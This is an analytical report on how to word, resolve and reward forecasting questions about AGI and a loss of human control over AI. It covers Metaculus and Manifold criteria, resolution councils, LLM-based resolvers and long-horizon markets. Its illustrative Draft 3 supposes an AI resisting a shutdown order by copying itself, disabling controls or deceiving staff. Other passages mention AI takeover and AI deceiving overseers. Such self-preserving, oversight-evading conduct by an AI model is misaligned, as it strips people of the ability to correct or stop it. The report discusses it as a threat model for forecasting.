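By September 2026, the lack of testing had become a better explanation. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in its unfamiliar games. Those games don't require quick reactions, as Montezuma's Revenge does, so the result doesn't prove that Astra could learn it. But the result removes much of the reason to think learning a new game is still the obstacle. Companies also have little to gain from publishing results on a game from 1984.

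The Turing test has a similar problem. Developers train their assistants to say that they are AI and to refuse dangerous requests, so a judge could identify one by asking how to make a chemical weapon. Somebody would have to build a system that is good at pretending to be human for it to pass, and the companies best able to do this have reasons not to.

People have long worried that many Metaculus users forecast the title instead of the criteria. The later median is some evidence against this. If most users had been forecasting "AGI" in a loose sense, a year of surprisingly fast progress should have moved the median earlier.

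### Markets whose author left

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was one of a series of markets that a single user opened for nearly every year up to 2048. The description defined AGI as AI that can reason, plan, learn quickly and in theory perform any intellectual task a person can. The market would resolve to yes if somebody created and publicly announced such a system before 2026. The user set no test for whether a system met the definition, and later deleted their account.

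A moderator called dreev then asked the traders what to do. One proposal was to follow Manifold's most prominent AGI market, *AGI When?*, which relies on a long Turing test. The moderator took this to mean a test with AI experts as judges and PhD scientists as the human participants. Several traders objected that they had bet on no because the author seemed to want more than a Turing test. One argued that experts who knew the latest models' weaknesses would fill the test with trick questions that many humans would fail too.

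Another proposal was to define AGI as a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over a remote job much as a new employee would. A trader replied that the description required AGI to learn quickly from experience, and that such a system might replace a programmer on one project without doing so. Someone else suggested measuring the share of remote jobs that AI could do, but counting the jobs AI had actually taken over would partly measure how fast businesses adopt new tools. Not everyone wanted to cancel the markets, since that would take back profits people had made years earlier. The moderator disclosed a conflict of interest, having bet heavily against AGI arriving soon.

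The 2026 market traded at 1.1%, so the choice of definition made little difference to it, but the choice matters more for later years. Suppose a trader gives a 40% chance that AI will pass the long Turing test by some deadline and a 10% chance that it will also learn on the job like a person. If the trader thinks the moderators are equally likely to pick either definition, the contract is worth 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. An observer would read this as a 25% chance of AGI, although the trader doesn't assign that probability to AGI under either definition.

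Company leaders can also announce a milestone without any agreement that it has been reached. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. Traders could argue about whether those remarks counted under the deleted author's wording, but the remarks clearly wouldn't count under the stricter Metaculus question, which requires a developer to state that the system meets the listed criteria, including the one about the model car.

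### Do the tests track danger?

Even clear tests may have little to do with irreversible events. Critics of the two Metaculus questions say that a system could pass an exam, play a game and hold a conversation without being able to harm anybody. Defenders answer that a single system able to pass such varied tests could probably do most human work, including AI research. It could then improve itself, and its successors might be beyond human control.

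The critics reply that the criteria don't forbid training a system for exactly these tests. Someone could fine-tune an existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the Atari game. The result would count as unified because it would be one neural network, but it might be worse than the original model at everything else. Defenders accept that this is possible but point out that nobody seems to have done it.

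The critics make the stronger case about what the wording allows. The defenders are probably right about how a system would pass in practice, at least as long as no one has a strong reason to train for the tests, such as a large prize for resolving the question.

An AI might also become powerful enough to end people's influence before it passes the tests. An AI that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot's hands would fail the stricter question, and so would one that refused to impersonate a human. Both sides in the dispute came to favour asking directly about AI research, for instance whether AI can do it as well as the best employees of AI companies. One defender cautioned that the point of no return might already have passed by the time anyone could resolve such a question.

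### Five ways that wording fails

The problems with these questions recur often enough to have names, and each leaves signs in the comments and the forecasts.

A stale proxy is a test that once stood for something important but that people no longer bother to run. Commenters start to say that the question has been answered in spirit, while the median forecast stays about the same distance in the future. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* requires an AI to learn the game in under 30 minutes. Its median was July 2025 in December 2024, January 2026 the following spring, and April 2026 by November 2025. Anthony (2017) posed an easier version, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?*, which closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. It still had no published answer more than seven years later.

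When a question's literal criteria differ from its intended meaning, traders begin to bet on technicalities. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which was based on the Metaculus criteria, one trader bet 500 units of play money on no because of the Atari game and the word "unified". The market stood at 29% in March 2025. Another sign of this gap is a second market on whether the original question means what it seems to. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, but that reflects the opinions of only seven traders.

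Unobserved success occurs when AI can do something, or has done it, but nobody has shown it publicly. A trader in *AGI When?* wondered how anyone could know that current AI wouldn't pass, since no one had scheduled a test. *Hurtling through 2026* asks whether AI agents can plan a child's birthday party from start to finish, and concludes that they might be able to, but only with more effort and expense than anyone wants to spend on a party. In such cases, the price may be low because traders doubt that anyone will demonstrate the ability, even if they think AI has it. If someone then runs the test, the price can jump even though AI hasn't changed recently.

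A change to a question's definition is harder to spot afterwards, because people may see only the latest version. The stricter Metaculus question opened in August 2020 but names a "circa-2021" model car, so part of its text probably dates from after the first forecasts. The copy on Manifold requires at least 75% in every exam subject, but the copy from March 2026 requires only the 90% average, so a model that scored 60% in one subject and very well in the others could now pass. Tests change too, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after publishing its results for GPT-6 Astra.

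The signs that a question's definition is shifting are requests for clarification, edits to the description, and price changes that follow those edits rather than news about AI. Manifold's *AI for AI 1*, a market on when AI can do a junior engineer's machine-learning work, limited this by allowing changes to its criteria for only one month. A dated list of edits would also help, because forecasters could see which version an old forecast was about.

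Disjunctive wording lets a question resolve yes in any of several ways, and forecasters may think only of the most obvious one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody demonstrates a qualifying system by a given date, a 20% chance that the developers only make a credible statement, and a 10% chance that only a committee vote settles it. The probability of yes is then 60%, twice what a forecaster thinking only of demonstrations would say. Commenters on such questions argue about whether a minor condition has already been met, and prices can move as much after a press release as after a test.

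Loose resolution rules can also leave a question unresolved. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024 with a community prediction of 60% from 791 forecasters, but no one had yet resolved it.

### Rewriting a question about the point of no return

The three drafts below are this report's own illustrations, and no platform has posted them. They start from a question many people care about: "When will AI pass the point of no return?" Two forecasters could agree about every future event and still answer it differently. The first draft names an actor and something the actor could lose.

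> **Draft 1.** When will the US federal government lose the ability to shut down the most capable AI systems in the country?

This draft loses much of the meaning because it covers only one country and leaves out ways of losing influence that don't involve shutdown, such as AI propaganda that makes sensible public debate impossible. If the government could still shut AI down but no longer wanted to, the answer would be "not yet". The draft is also about whether a shutdown is possible, which nobody could determine without trying one, so the second draft is about an attempt.

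> **Draft 2.** Before 2036, will an AI system in the United States still be running a week after a federal agency orders its operator to shut it down?

People could observe this event, but it is no longer the same as losing the ability. The answer would be yes if a company ignored the order or a judge suspended it, even though the AI had done nothing. If the government never issued an order, the answer would be no, however powerful AI had become. The third draft covers these cases and adds the missing rules.

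> **Draft 3.** If at least one federal shutdown order takes effect between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035, will an AI system, through its own actions, keep running in the United States for more than 168 hours after such an order takes effect? An order is a written instruction from a federal agency or court to stop every copy of a named AI system in US data centres. Drills count if the operator has to carry out a full shutdown. The system's training must have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The question resolves yes if at least one copy in the United States is still running after 168 hours, mainly because the system copied itself, disabled controls or deceived staff. Lawsuits, refusals by the operator and ordinary faults don't count. The evidence must be a public report by the agency that issued the order, the Government Accountability Office or a committee of Congress. Reports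 published up to 31 December 2037 are admissible, so an event that was secret at first can still count if the order took effect in the period. If none of these bodies is able to publish a report, a panel named before the question opens decides from other public documents. If no order takes effect in the period, the platform annuls the question.

The last rule has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the government issues an order or holds a drill in those nine years and, if it does, a 10% chance that at least one shutdown fails in the specified way. If the question resolved to no when there was no order or drill, the right forecast would be 0.4 × 10% = 4%. That could look reassuring, even though the figure would be low mainly because a shutdown would probably not be attempted. With the annulment rule, the right forecast is 10%, but there is a 60% chance that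 the question is annulled and nobody receives a score. Forecasters could estimate that chance in a companion question about whether any order or drill will take place.

Draft 3 is clearer but loses more of the original meaning. Successful drills would still be weak evidence of control. A government that depends on AI might never dare to issue an order, and the platform would then annul the question in one of the futures people most wanted to know about. The computing threshold could become outdated if developers learned to train dangerous systems with fewer operations. If AI controlled what the agencies published, their reports would no longer be reliable.

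A yes wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent, either. If a drill failed in 2030, engineers might cut the power by hand in the second week and then fit better switches, leaving the government more able to shut AI down than before.

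## Deciding who judges the outcome

Draft 3 relies on reports from public agencies, but somebody would still have to decide whether an AI system kept running "mainly because" of its own actions. If the system deceived a technician and the backup switch was also broken, a careful official could name either as the main cause. A rule could be added for that situation, but it wouldn't cover every unforeseen case that might come up.

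A carefully worded LEAP question has already needed a ruling of this kind. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated when the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. That is a fair reading of "initial public release", but a forecaster who expected governments to start restricting dangerous models might still feel they were right.

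Irreversibility is harder to judge because it is a claim about what people could still do. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitively that the event did or did not meet the criteria. If no government tried to shut AI down in 2033, a clairvoyant could see that, but could not see whether a shutdown would have worked.

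Whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its creators didn't supply is one example Metaculus gives of a question that does poorly on this test. In its guidelines, Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several specific ones. That is a good way to collect evidence about a point of no return, but somebody still has to decide what the evidence shows as a whole.

Letting a judge settle unclear cases involves a trade-off between how ambiguous a question is and how well it matches what the asker wants to know, according to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. A judge who can follow the spirit of a question may give a more useful answer, but forecasters then have to predict how the judge will rule as well as what will happen.

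### Standing councils

The founders of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council wanted a way to answer questions about what AI could do. In one of their examples, somebody predicts in 2000 that by 2020 an AI could become superhuman at the board game Othello just by playing against itself. Methods available in 2020 could very probably have achieved this, but nobody had bothered to build the program, so a strict resolver would have to say no. The founders proposed asking instead whether, with 2020 technology and a fixed budget, it would seem more than 95% certain that someone who tried would succeed. A group of AI researchers would vote on the answer.

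The organisers planned to start the council with at least five members from different organisations and branches of AI. Members would meet about four times a year and decide by majority, without having to give reasons. The organisers would add each verdict to a public dictionary to guide later cases. If the council grew large enough, they could also choose at random who voted on each question.

Choosing council members at random makes them harder to lobby, and the council can replace anyone who dies or resigns. However, outsiders can't easily challenge a verdict given without reasons. Members who work for AI companies would also have a stake in some questions, since a vote that people had lost control of AI could hurt their employer.

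The council could apply the Othello method to shutdown by asking whether an order issued on a given day would have failed. That would be harder to judge than the Othello question, because AI researchers have seen the relevant methods master similar games, but nobody has seen a government try to shut down an AI that resists. Under the 95% threshold, a council that thought control was 90% likely to be gone would also have to vote no, and the public might find that reassuring. It would be better for the council to publish its probability.

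A council is most useful when it can find out things that forecasters couldn't have known. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned, leaves many questions to a council's best estimate. One is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. By 2040, a council could examine budgets and data centres that don't exist yet. Another is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. According to a note beside it, a council wouldn't necessarily know more about this than the forecasters, which partly defeats the purpose of having one.

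Metaculus rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the effort. It reserves its own councils for questions that might be in the top 1% for impact. If a council member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement. This allows the question to be resolved but gives Metaculus some influence over the verdict.

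Metaculus can also change a resolution that turns out to have been wrong given the information available at the time. A question about a point of no return needs a broader rule, because the decisive evidence might come out years later. It also needs a rule for cases with little evidence. Metaculus warns that a heavy burden of proof biases a question towards resolving no, and it is very hard to prove that nobody could have reversed something.

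### A named person

Question 51 of the XPT was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the risks of superintelligent AI, would affirm that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The median expert gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%.

This design spares the organisers much of the work of defining AGI, and a public statement by one person is easy to check. But the outcome then depends heavily on Bostrom. He would turn 127 in 2100, five years past the longest documented human life, so a question that runs until then needs a rule for replacing him. He might also change his mind about what AGI means, and a company that wanted the question to resolve yes could try to persuade him directly, for example by inviting him to a demonstration.

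The forecasters knew they were predicting a person's opinion. One team listed unknown obstacles to AGI and to "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the things that might prevent a yes.

The forecasts suggest that Bostrom is more likely to affirm AGI by a given date than AGI is to exist by then, the opposite of what we would expect if he were simply hard to convince. Interpolating linearly between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that he affirms AGI by 2070, but in the survey after the tournament their median for AGI itself by that year was 13%. About 30 superforecasters answered the Bostrom question and 78 answered the survey, though the medians on the Bostrom question barely change when limited to people who answered both. Hadshar cautions that the definitions differ too much for firm conclusions. Perhaps forecasters expected Bostrom to accept a weaker system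 than the survey's definition required. The superforecasters' 74.8% for 2100 is a forecast of Bostrom's judgment and shouldn't be quoted as their probability of AGI by then.

### A vote of the panel

The answer to LEAP's question about AGI depends on whether more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists. Several hundred people are harder to sway than one philosopher, and the panel can continue if a member dies. But the question covers the years up to 2100, while the institute has planned LEAP only through 2028. If the vote takes place in 2050, somebody will have to recruit most of the voters, and whom they recruit could decide the result. A panel drawn mainly from AI companies might recognise AGI years before a panel of economists would.

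The voters may also be forecasters with prizes at stake. A panelist who predicted 2035 has a small incentive to vote yes in 2035. One vote among hundreds rarely changes the result, but the incentive could affect it if many panelists had predicted similar dates.

Voters would also need to know which definition to apply. In the main text of its article on the results, the Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but in a footnote it refers to "the top human performance". In the article's heading, the institute states that most experts expect AGI before 2100, but the panelists had estimated the chance that the panel would agree AGI exists. AGI could arrive before 2100 without the panel agreeing by then that it exists, if the panel were slow to recognise it or had stopped meeting.

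### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The institute had already run into this problem in November 2025, when it published the results of LEAP's first surveys. Panelists had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert's answer for that scenario was 23%, which the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

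The LEAP survey was about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". A footnote in the report described the answer as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text described it as the probability that progress would be rapid. These are three different quantities. A forum user called Yarrow Bouchard objected, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal set out the problem in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

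Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has probability *p*. They expect a share *r* of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share *s* to choose it otherwise. The share they should expect overall is

*v* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*.

The survey collected only *v*, which isn't enough to work out *p*. The three imaginary forecasters in this table would all answer 23%.

| Forecaster's view of the panel | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
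|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right and unanimous | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Easily impressed | 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| Slow to recognise rapid progress | 60% | 35% | 5% | 23% |

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. titotal gives the example of someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely and strongly trusts the panel. The institute used squared-error scoring, which rewards people for giving the mean of what they expect, so this person should answer about 35%. If the institute had scored by the absolute size of the error, which rewards giving the median, the best answer would have been about 20%.

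Few panelists are likely to have worked this out. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. titotal argues that the result is difficult to interpret at all, because nobody knows which question each person answered.

Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger of the institute defended the design. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so the institute can't score a direct forecast of rapid progress, but it can count votes. Karger gave the example of Bob, a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still earn a good score by predicting what his colleagues will say. titotal replied that a single number can't separate what Bob thinks about AI from what he thinks about the panel. Karger also argued that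 several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

By early December the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This is accurate but less useful to someone who wants to know how likely rapid progress is. titotal suggests asking panelists for that probability directly, even though nobody can score it. Panelists would also estimate how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and how many colleagues would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid. The institute could score these additional answers and use them to see how much each panelist trusts the panel.

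### Automated resolution

Language models can settle simple questions with little human effort. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and to look up the answers in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 then decided. An expert forecaster resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each, and found four errors. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

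These questions were easy to judge. The agents had drafted about 14,000, and the system kept only those that met several requirements, including a rating from another agent that they were very certain to be resolvable. They don't test how well a model would judge whether people could still have regained control of AI.

The type of error is also worrying. In two of the four cases, the system should have annulled the question because the necessary data wasn't available. On their own, the three Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, partly because they tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. People may often not know whether a point of no return has been passed, and a resolver that almost always answers yes or no would hide that uncertainty.

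Whoever writes the instructions can influence the result. Two of the Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the differently instructed agent on at least 100. Outsiders could also influence the result by planting misleading web pages. Companies retire models after a few years, so a question that resolves in 2035 needs a rule for choosing a successor model. And if people had lost control of AI systems, the AI judging the question might be one of them.

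### Choosing a resolver

A platform administrator can reasonably use named public sources to judge an observable event, such as a system still running 168 hours after a shutdown order. A language model can collect the evidence and propose an answer, as long as a person checks it and can annul the question. A council would add cost and delay without knowing much more than the administrator.

Judging whether a contested threshold such as AGI has been crossed requires people who can apply the definition to systems its writers didn't foresee. A small council is probably better than a panel vote if its members disclose their financial interests, publish their reasons and don't forecast the question themselves. If the organisers prefer a panel vote, they should decide in advance how they will recruit future voters, and separately ask forecasters for their own probability that the threshold will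 be crossed. A named person is a good choice mainly when people want to know that person's opinion, or when a council can't meet.

A claim of irreversibility also needs a council, but with different members and a different task. If the claim is about shutting down data centres, the council needs AI researchers and people who have run data centres and carried out emergency orders. It should see the results of drills. The question has to specify the actor, the means, the acceptable losses and the time allowed, or members will disagree because they are imagining different shutdowns. Each member should then give a probability that the attempt would have failed. Forecasters are still predicting expert opinion, and the organisers should label the forecast that way.

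Organisers can run this question alongside one about an observable event. For example, an administrator could resolve Draft 3 from agency reports, while a council at the end of 2035 estimated the chance that a real shutdown order issued that day would fail. If every drill had succeeded but the council said 40%, readers would know the experts didn't trust the drills, and could look at their reasons. Averaging the two results would hide that disagreement.

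Another option is to give the same question to two separate councils and annul it if they disagree. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right in 81% of cases, both be wrong in 1%, and disagree in the other 18%. When they agree, they will be right about 99% of the time. Real councils would do worse because they would read the same reports and might be misled by the same false one. Choosing members from different countries and professions would help, as would keeping the councils from conferring before they vote.

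## Rewarding forecasters when the answer comes late or never

Prediction markets and tournaments use rewards to get people to research a question and report what they believe. If a council will rule in 2046 on whether people could still have shut AI down, a forecaster who answers in 2026 must wait twenty years to find out how they did. A reward that far away does little to motivate anyone, and if the event is human extinction, the reward never arrives.

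### Why long-dated markets misprice

Suppose a contract pays $1 in 20 years if an event happens, and it trades at 5 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 10% likely expects to get back 10 cents on average. But doubling money over 20 years is a return of only 2^(1/20) − 1, or about 3.5% a year. If the trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere, 5 cents would grow to about 13 cents in that time. So the contract isn't worth buying, even though its price is half the payout the trader expects.

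A price that is too high is even harder to profit from. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the same trader can pay 70 cents for a contract that returns $1 if the event doesn't happen. The trader expects 90 cents back, a return of (0.90/0.70)^(1/20) − 1, or about 1.3% a year.

More generally, a trader who gives the event probability *p*, must wait *T* years and can earn a yearly return *r* elsewhere will buy "yes" only if it costs less than *p*/(1 + *r*)^*T*, and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*. At any price in between, they do better not to trade. The table shows these limits for a trader who gives the event a 10% probability and can earn 5% a year elsewhere.

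| Years until payment | Buys "yes" only below | Buys "no" only when "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 cents | 14.3 cents |
| 5 | 7.8 cents | 29.5 cents |
| 10 | 6.1 cents | 44.7 cents |
| 20 | 3.8 cents | 66.1 cents |

With 5% interest and a 20-year wait for the payout, a price of 5% and a price of 60% are both consistent with every trader believing the probability is 10%. If traders cared only about the final payout, there would be no market. Someone certain the event will happen would pay at most 38 cents today for a dollar in 20 years, and so would someone certain it won't. Together they would offer about 75 cents for a pair of contracts that costs a dollar. At the same interest rate, their offers would fall short of a dollar for any wait longer than about 14 years.

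People do trade on long-range questions, because they enjoy it or hope to sell early. Someone who buys at 5 cents and sells at 10 within a year doubles their money, but they are betting on other traders' opinions. "Yes" pays out as soon as the event happens, whereas anyone holding "no" has to wait for the deadline, so traders have less incentive to bet against prices that are too high.

One solution is for the exchange to invest the stakes and pass on the interest. At 5%, the dollar behind each pair of contracts grows to $2.65 in 20 years. The trader who paid 5 cents now expects 10% of $2.65, or about 27 cents, which is twice what the 5 cents would have grown to elsewhere. Even 3% interest would narrow the range of prices at which the trader stays out, from 62 percentage points to 32. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) tested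 this idea in a controlled market experiment. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), which estimates the discount for delay from prices on real markets, reports that interest improved both participation and accuracy.

Paying traders interest doesn't protect them if the exchange goes bankrupt before the question resolves. It also doesn't stop their attention from fading over the years, a problem noted in *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018). Play money lets traders take part without tying up their savings, but their attention still fades.

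### When winners can't spend the money

Nobody can collect on a contract that pays out if humanity goes extinct, even a trader who correctly predicts it. Someone who bets against extinction wins in every future where they are alive to be paid. The price can therefore stay near zero however likely traders think extinction is.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the employee does best by saying zero. Forecasting tournaments have the same problem with questions about extinction. The Brier score for a forecast *f* of extinction can only be *f*², because nobody would be around to calculate it if extinction happened. Forecasters therefore get the best score by answering zero, even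 though the Brier score normally rewards honesty.

Less extreme events also distort prices if they change what money is worth. Suppose traders give an event a 30% chance, and a dollar would be worth only a tenth as much to them afterwards. A "yes" contract is then worth 0.3 × 10 cents = 3 cents to them, and a "no" contract 70 cents. The two are equally good value when "yes" costs 3/73 of a dollar, so the market shows 4% although everybody believes 30%. The bias can also push the price up. If the event left people poor but the banks open, and a dollar became three times as valuable, the same calculation gives 90/160, or 56%, because traders would pay extra for "yes" contracts as insurance.

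Question writers should therefore ask whether courts, banks and property rights would survive the milestone. These institutions would survive a failed shutdown drill, a new licensing law or the automation of AI research. They might also last for several years after a point of no return, as in Kokotajlo's example of the confined AGI, so a contract on that point could pay out if a resolver could establish that it had been passed. Extinction is easier to define, but nobody could be paid after it, or after a takeover in which AI systems stopped respecting human property.

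### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can get around the survival problem if the optimist pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms published in Caplan (2017), the world has not ended if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. If everything looks normal, the terms disregard the possibility that an AI is deceiving everyone, so Caplan would win even if humanity had unknowingly passed a point of no return.

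Doubling the money over 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year. If both men could earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, the bet breaks even if the probability of doom is 1 − 1.02¹³/2, or about 35%. The bet is a good deal for Caplan if he thinks doom is less likely than that, and for Yudkowsky if he thinks it is more likely.

However, the bet is weak evidence of what either of them believed. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the world ended either. Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet on survival. He said the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view about the date.

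*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a steeper version that Greg Colbourn accepted in 2026. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, in less than four years. With the same 2% alternative, the bet is worthwhile for him only if he believes doom by 2030 is at least about 46% likely. He also made a larger bet on whether AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the other party puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year.

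Caplan thinks that people who expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. But someone who gives doom a 50% chance also has a 50% chance of having to live with the debt, and may want savings to spend on preventing doom. Lenders have to worry about repayment too, because a borrower who expects the world to end has little reason to set the money aside. Prepaid bets therefore stay small and depend on trust, and each one shows only whether somebody's probability of doom is above or below a threshold.

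### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The simplest version pays people when their answers match, but Lehmann shows that this can reward them for giving the answer they expect from others instead of the most precise one they know. For example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture will do better to label it "lynx" if other players probably won't know the species.

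Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tried to make matching more informative. Their method has four steps:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Members of each team research the question and share what they find with one another.
3. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
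4. The organisers pay each person according to the squared distance between their forecast and that median.

The payment can arrive within weeks, even for a question about extinction in 2100. It encourages honesty if forecasters expect the other team to be careful and unbiased, because their best guess at the other team's answer is then their own best guess at the truth. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*, and the best forecast is the weighted average

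*f* = (*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected forecast of the others) / (*α* + *π*).

The two quantities being averaged are equal as long as forecasters have no reason to think the others' information differs systematically from their own.

Forecasters could also agree because none of them did much work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If they are paid only for matching, none of them gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, the others have to do it too in order to match.

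To test the method, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases later that month. They randomly assigned 423 people to compete for $100 prizes based on the real outcomes and 428 to compete to predict the answers of 17 superforecasters. The other 433 could win a $100 prize only by lottery. The median errors below are in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, and lower is better.

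| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Rewarded by real outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 |
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring by outcomes, and both did better than the lottery. On a second measure that used people's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring by outcomes. Lehmann points out that the test favoured reciprocal scoring, because ordinary participants would naturally assume that superforecasters were close to the truth. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other might behave differently.

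A second study did use two such teams, each with about a dozen strong forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many American lives 13 policies against COVID-19 would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement doesn't show that the rankings were accurate. Only their forecasts of total deaths could be checked against what happened. For 2020, their combined median was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. For 2021, their combined median was 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September.

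Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Such misreporting is the main worry about using the method for AI. Suppose a forecaster has a good but little-known argument that a loss of control is 20% likely, and expects the other team's median to be 8%. If they care only about the prize, they should say 8%. If they care equally about the prize and the truth, they should say 14%, halfway between the two. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for articles that would convince anyone who read them, but many disputes about AI persist among people who have read the same arguments.

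*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for long-range questions. This seems reasonable as long as readers know that the forecasters were predicting one another, as they were when LEAP asked how its panel would vote.

### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and enter a new probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last forecast, *r*, then takes the place of the truth. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns

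*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀)),

where *q* is their own forecast and *q*₀ is the one before it. Someone who moves the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 units if the last forecast is 25%, and loses 0.053 if it is 8%. A person who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so a crowd can't make money by agreeing to say the same thing.

The last forecast stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most information. The flat fee keeps people near the end from profiting by misleading whoever comes last. Earlier forecasters have less influence on the last forecast because several people with new information come after them.

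Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and receive independent pieces of evidence. These are strong assumptions for AI forecasting. XPT participants mostly failed to persuade each other, and people who forecast AI tend to read the same papers and blogs. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market on people, but call such tests the most important next step.

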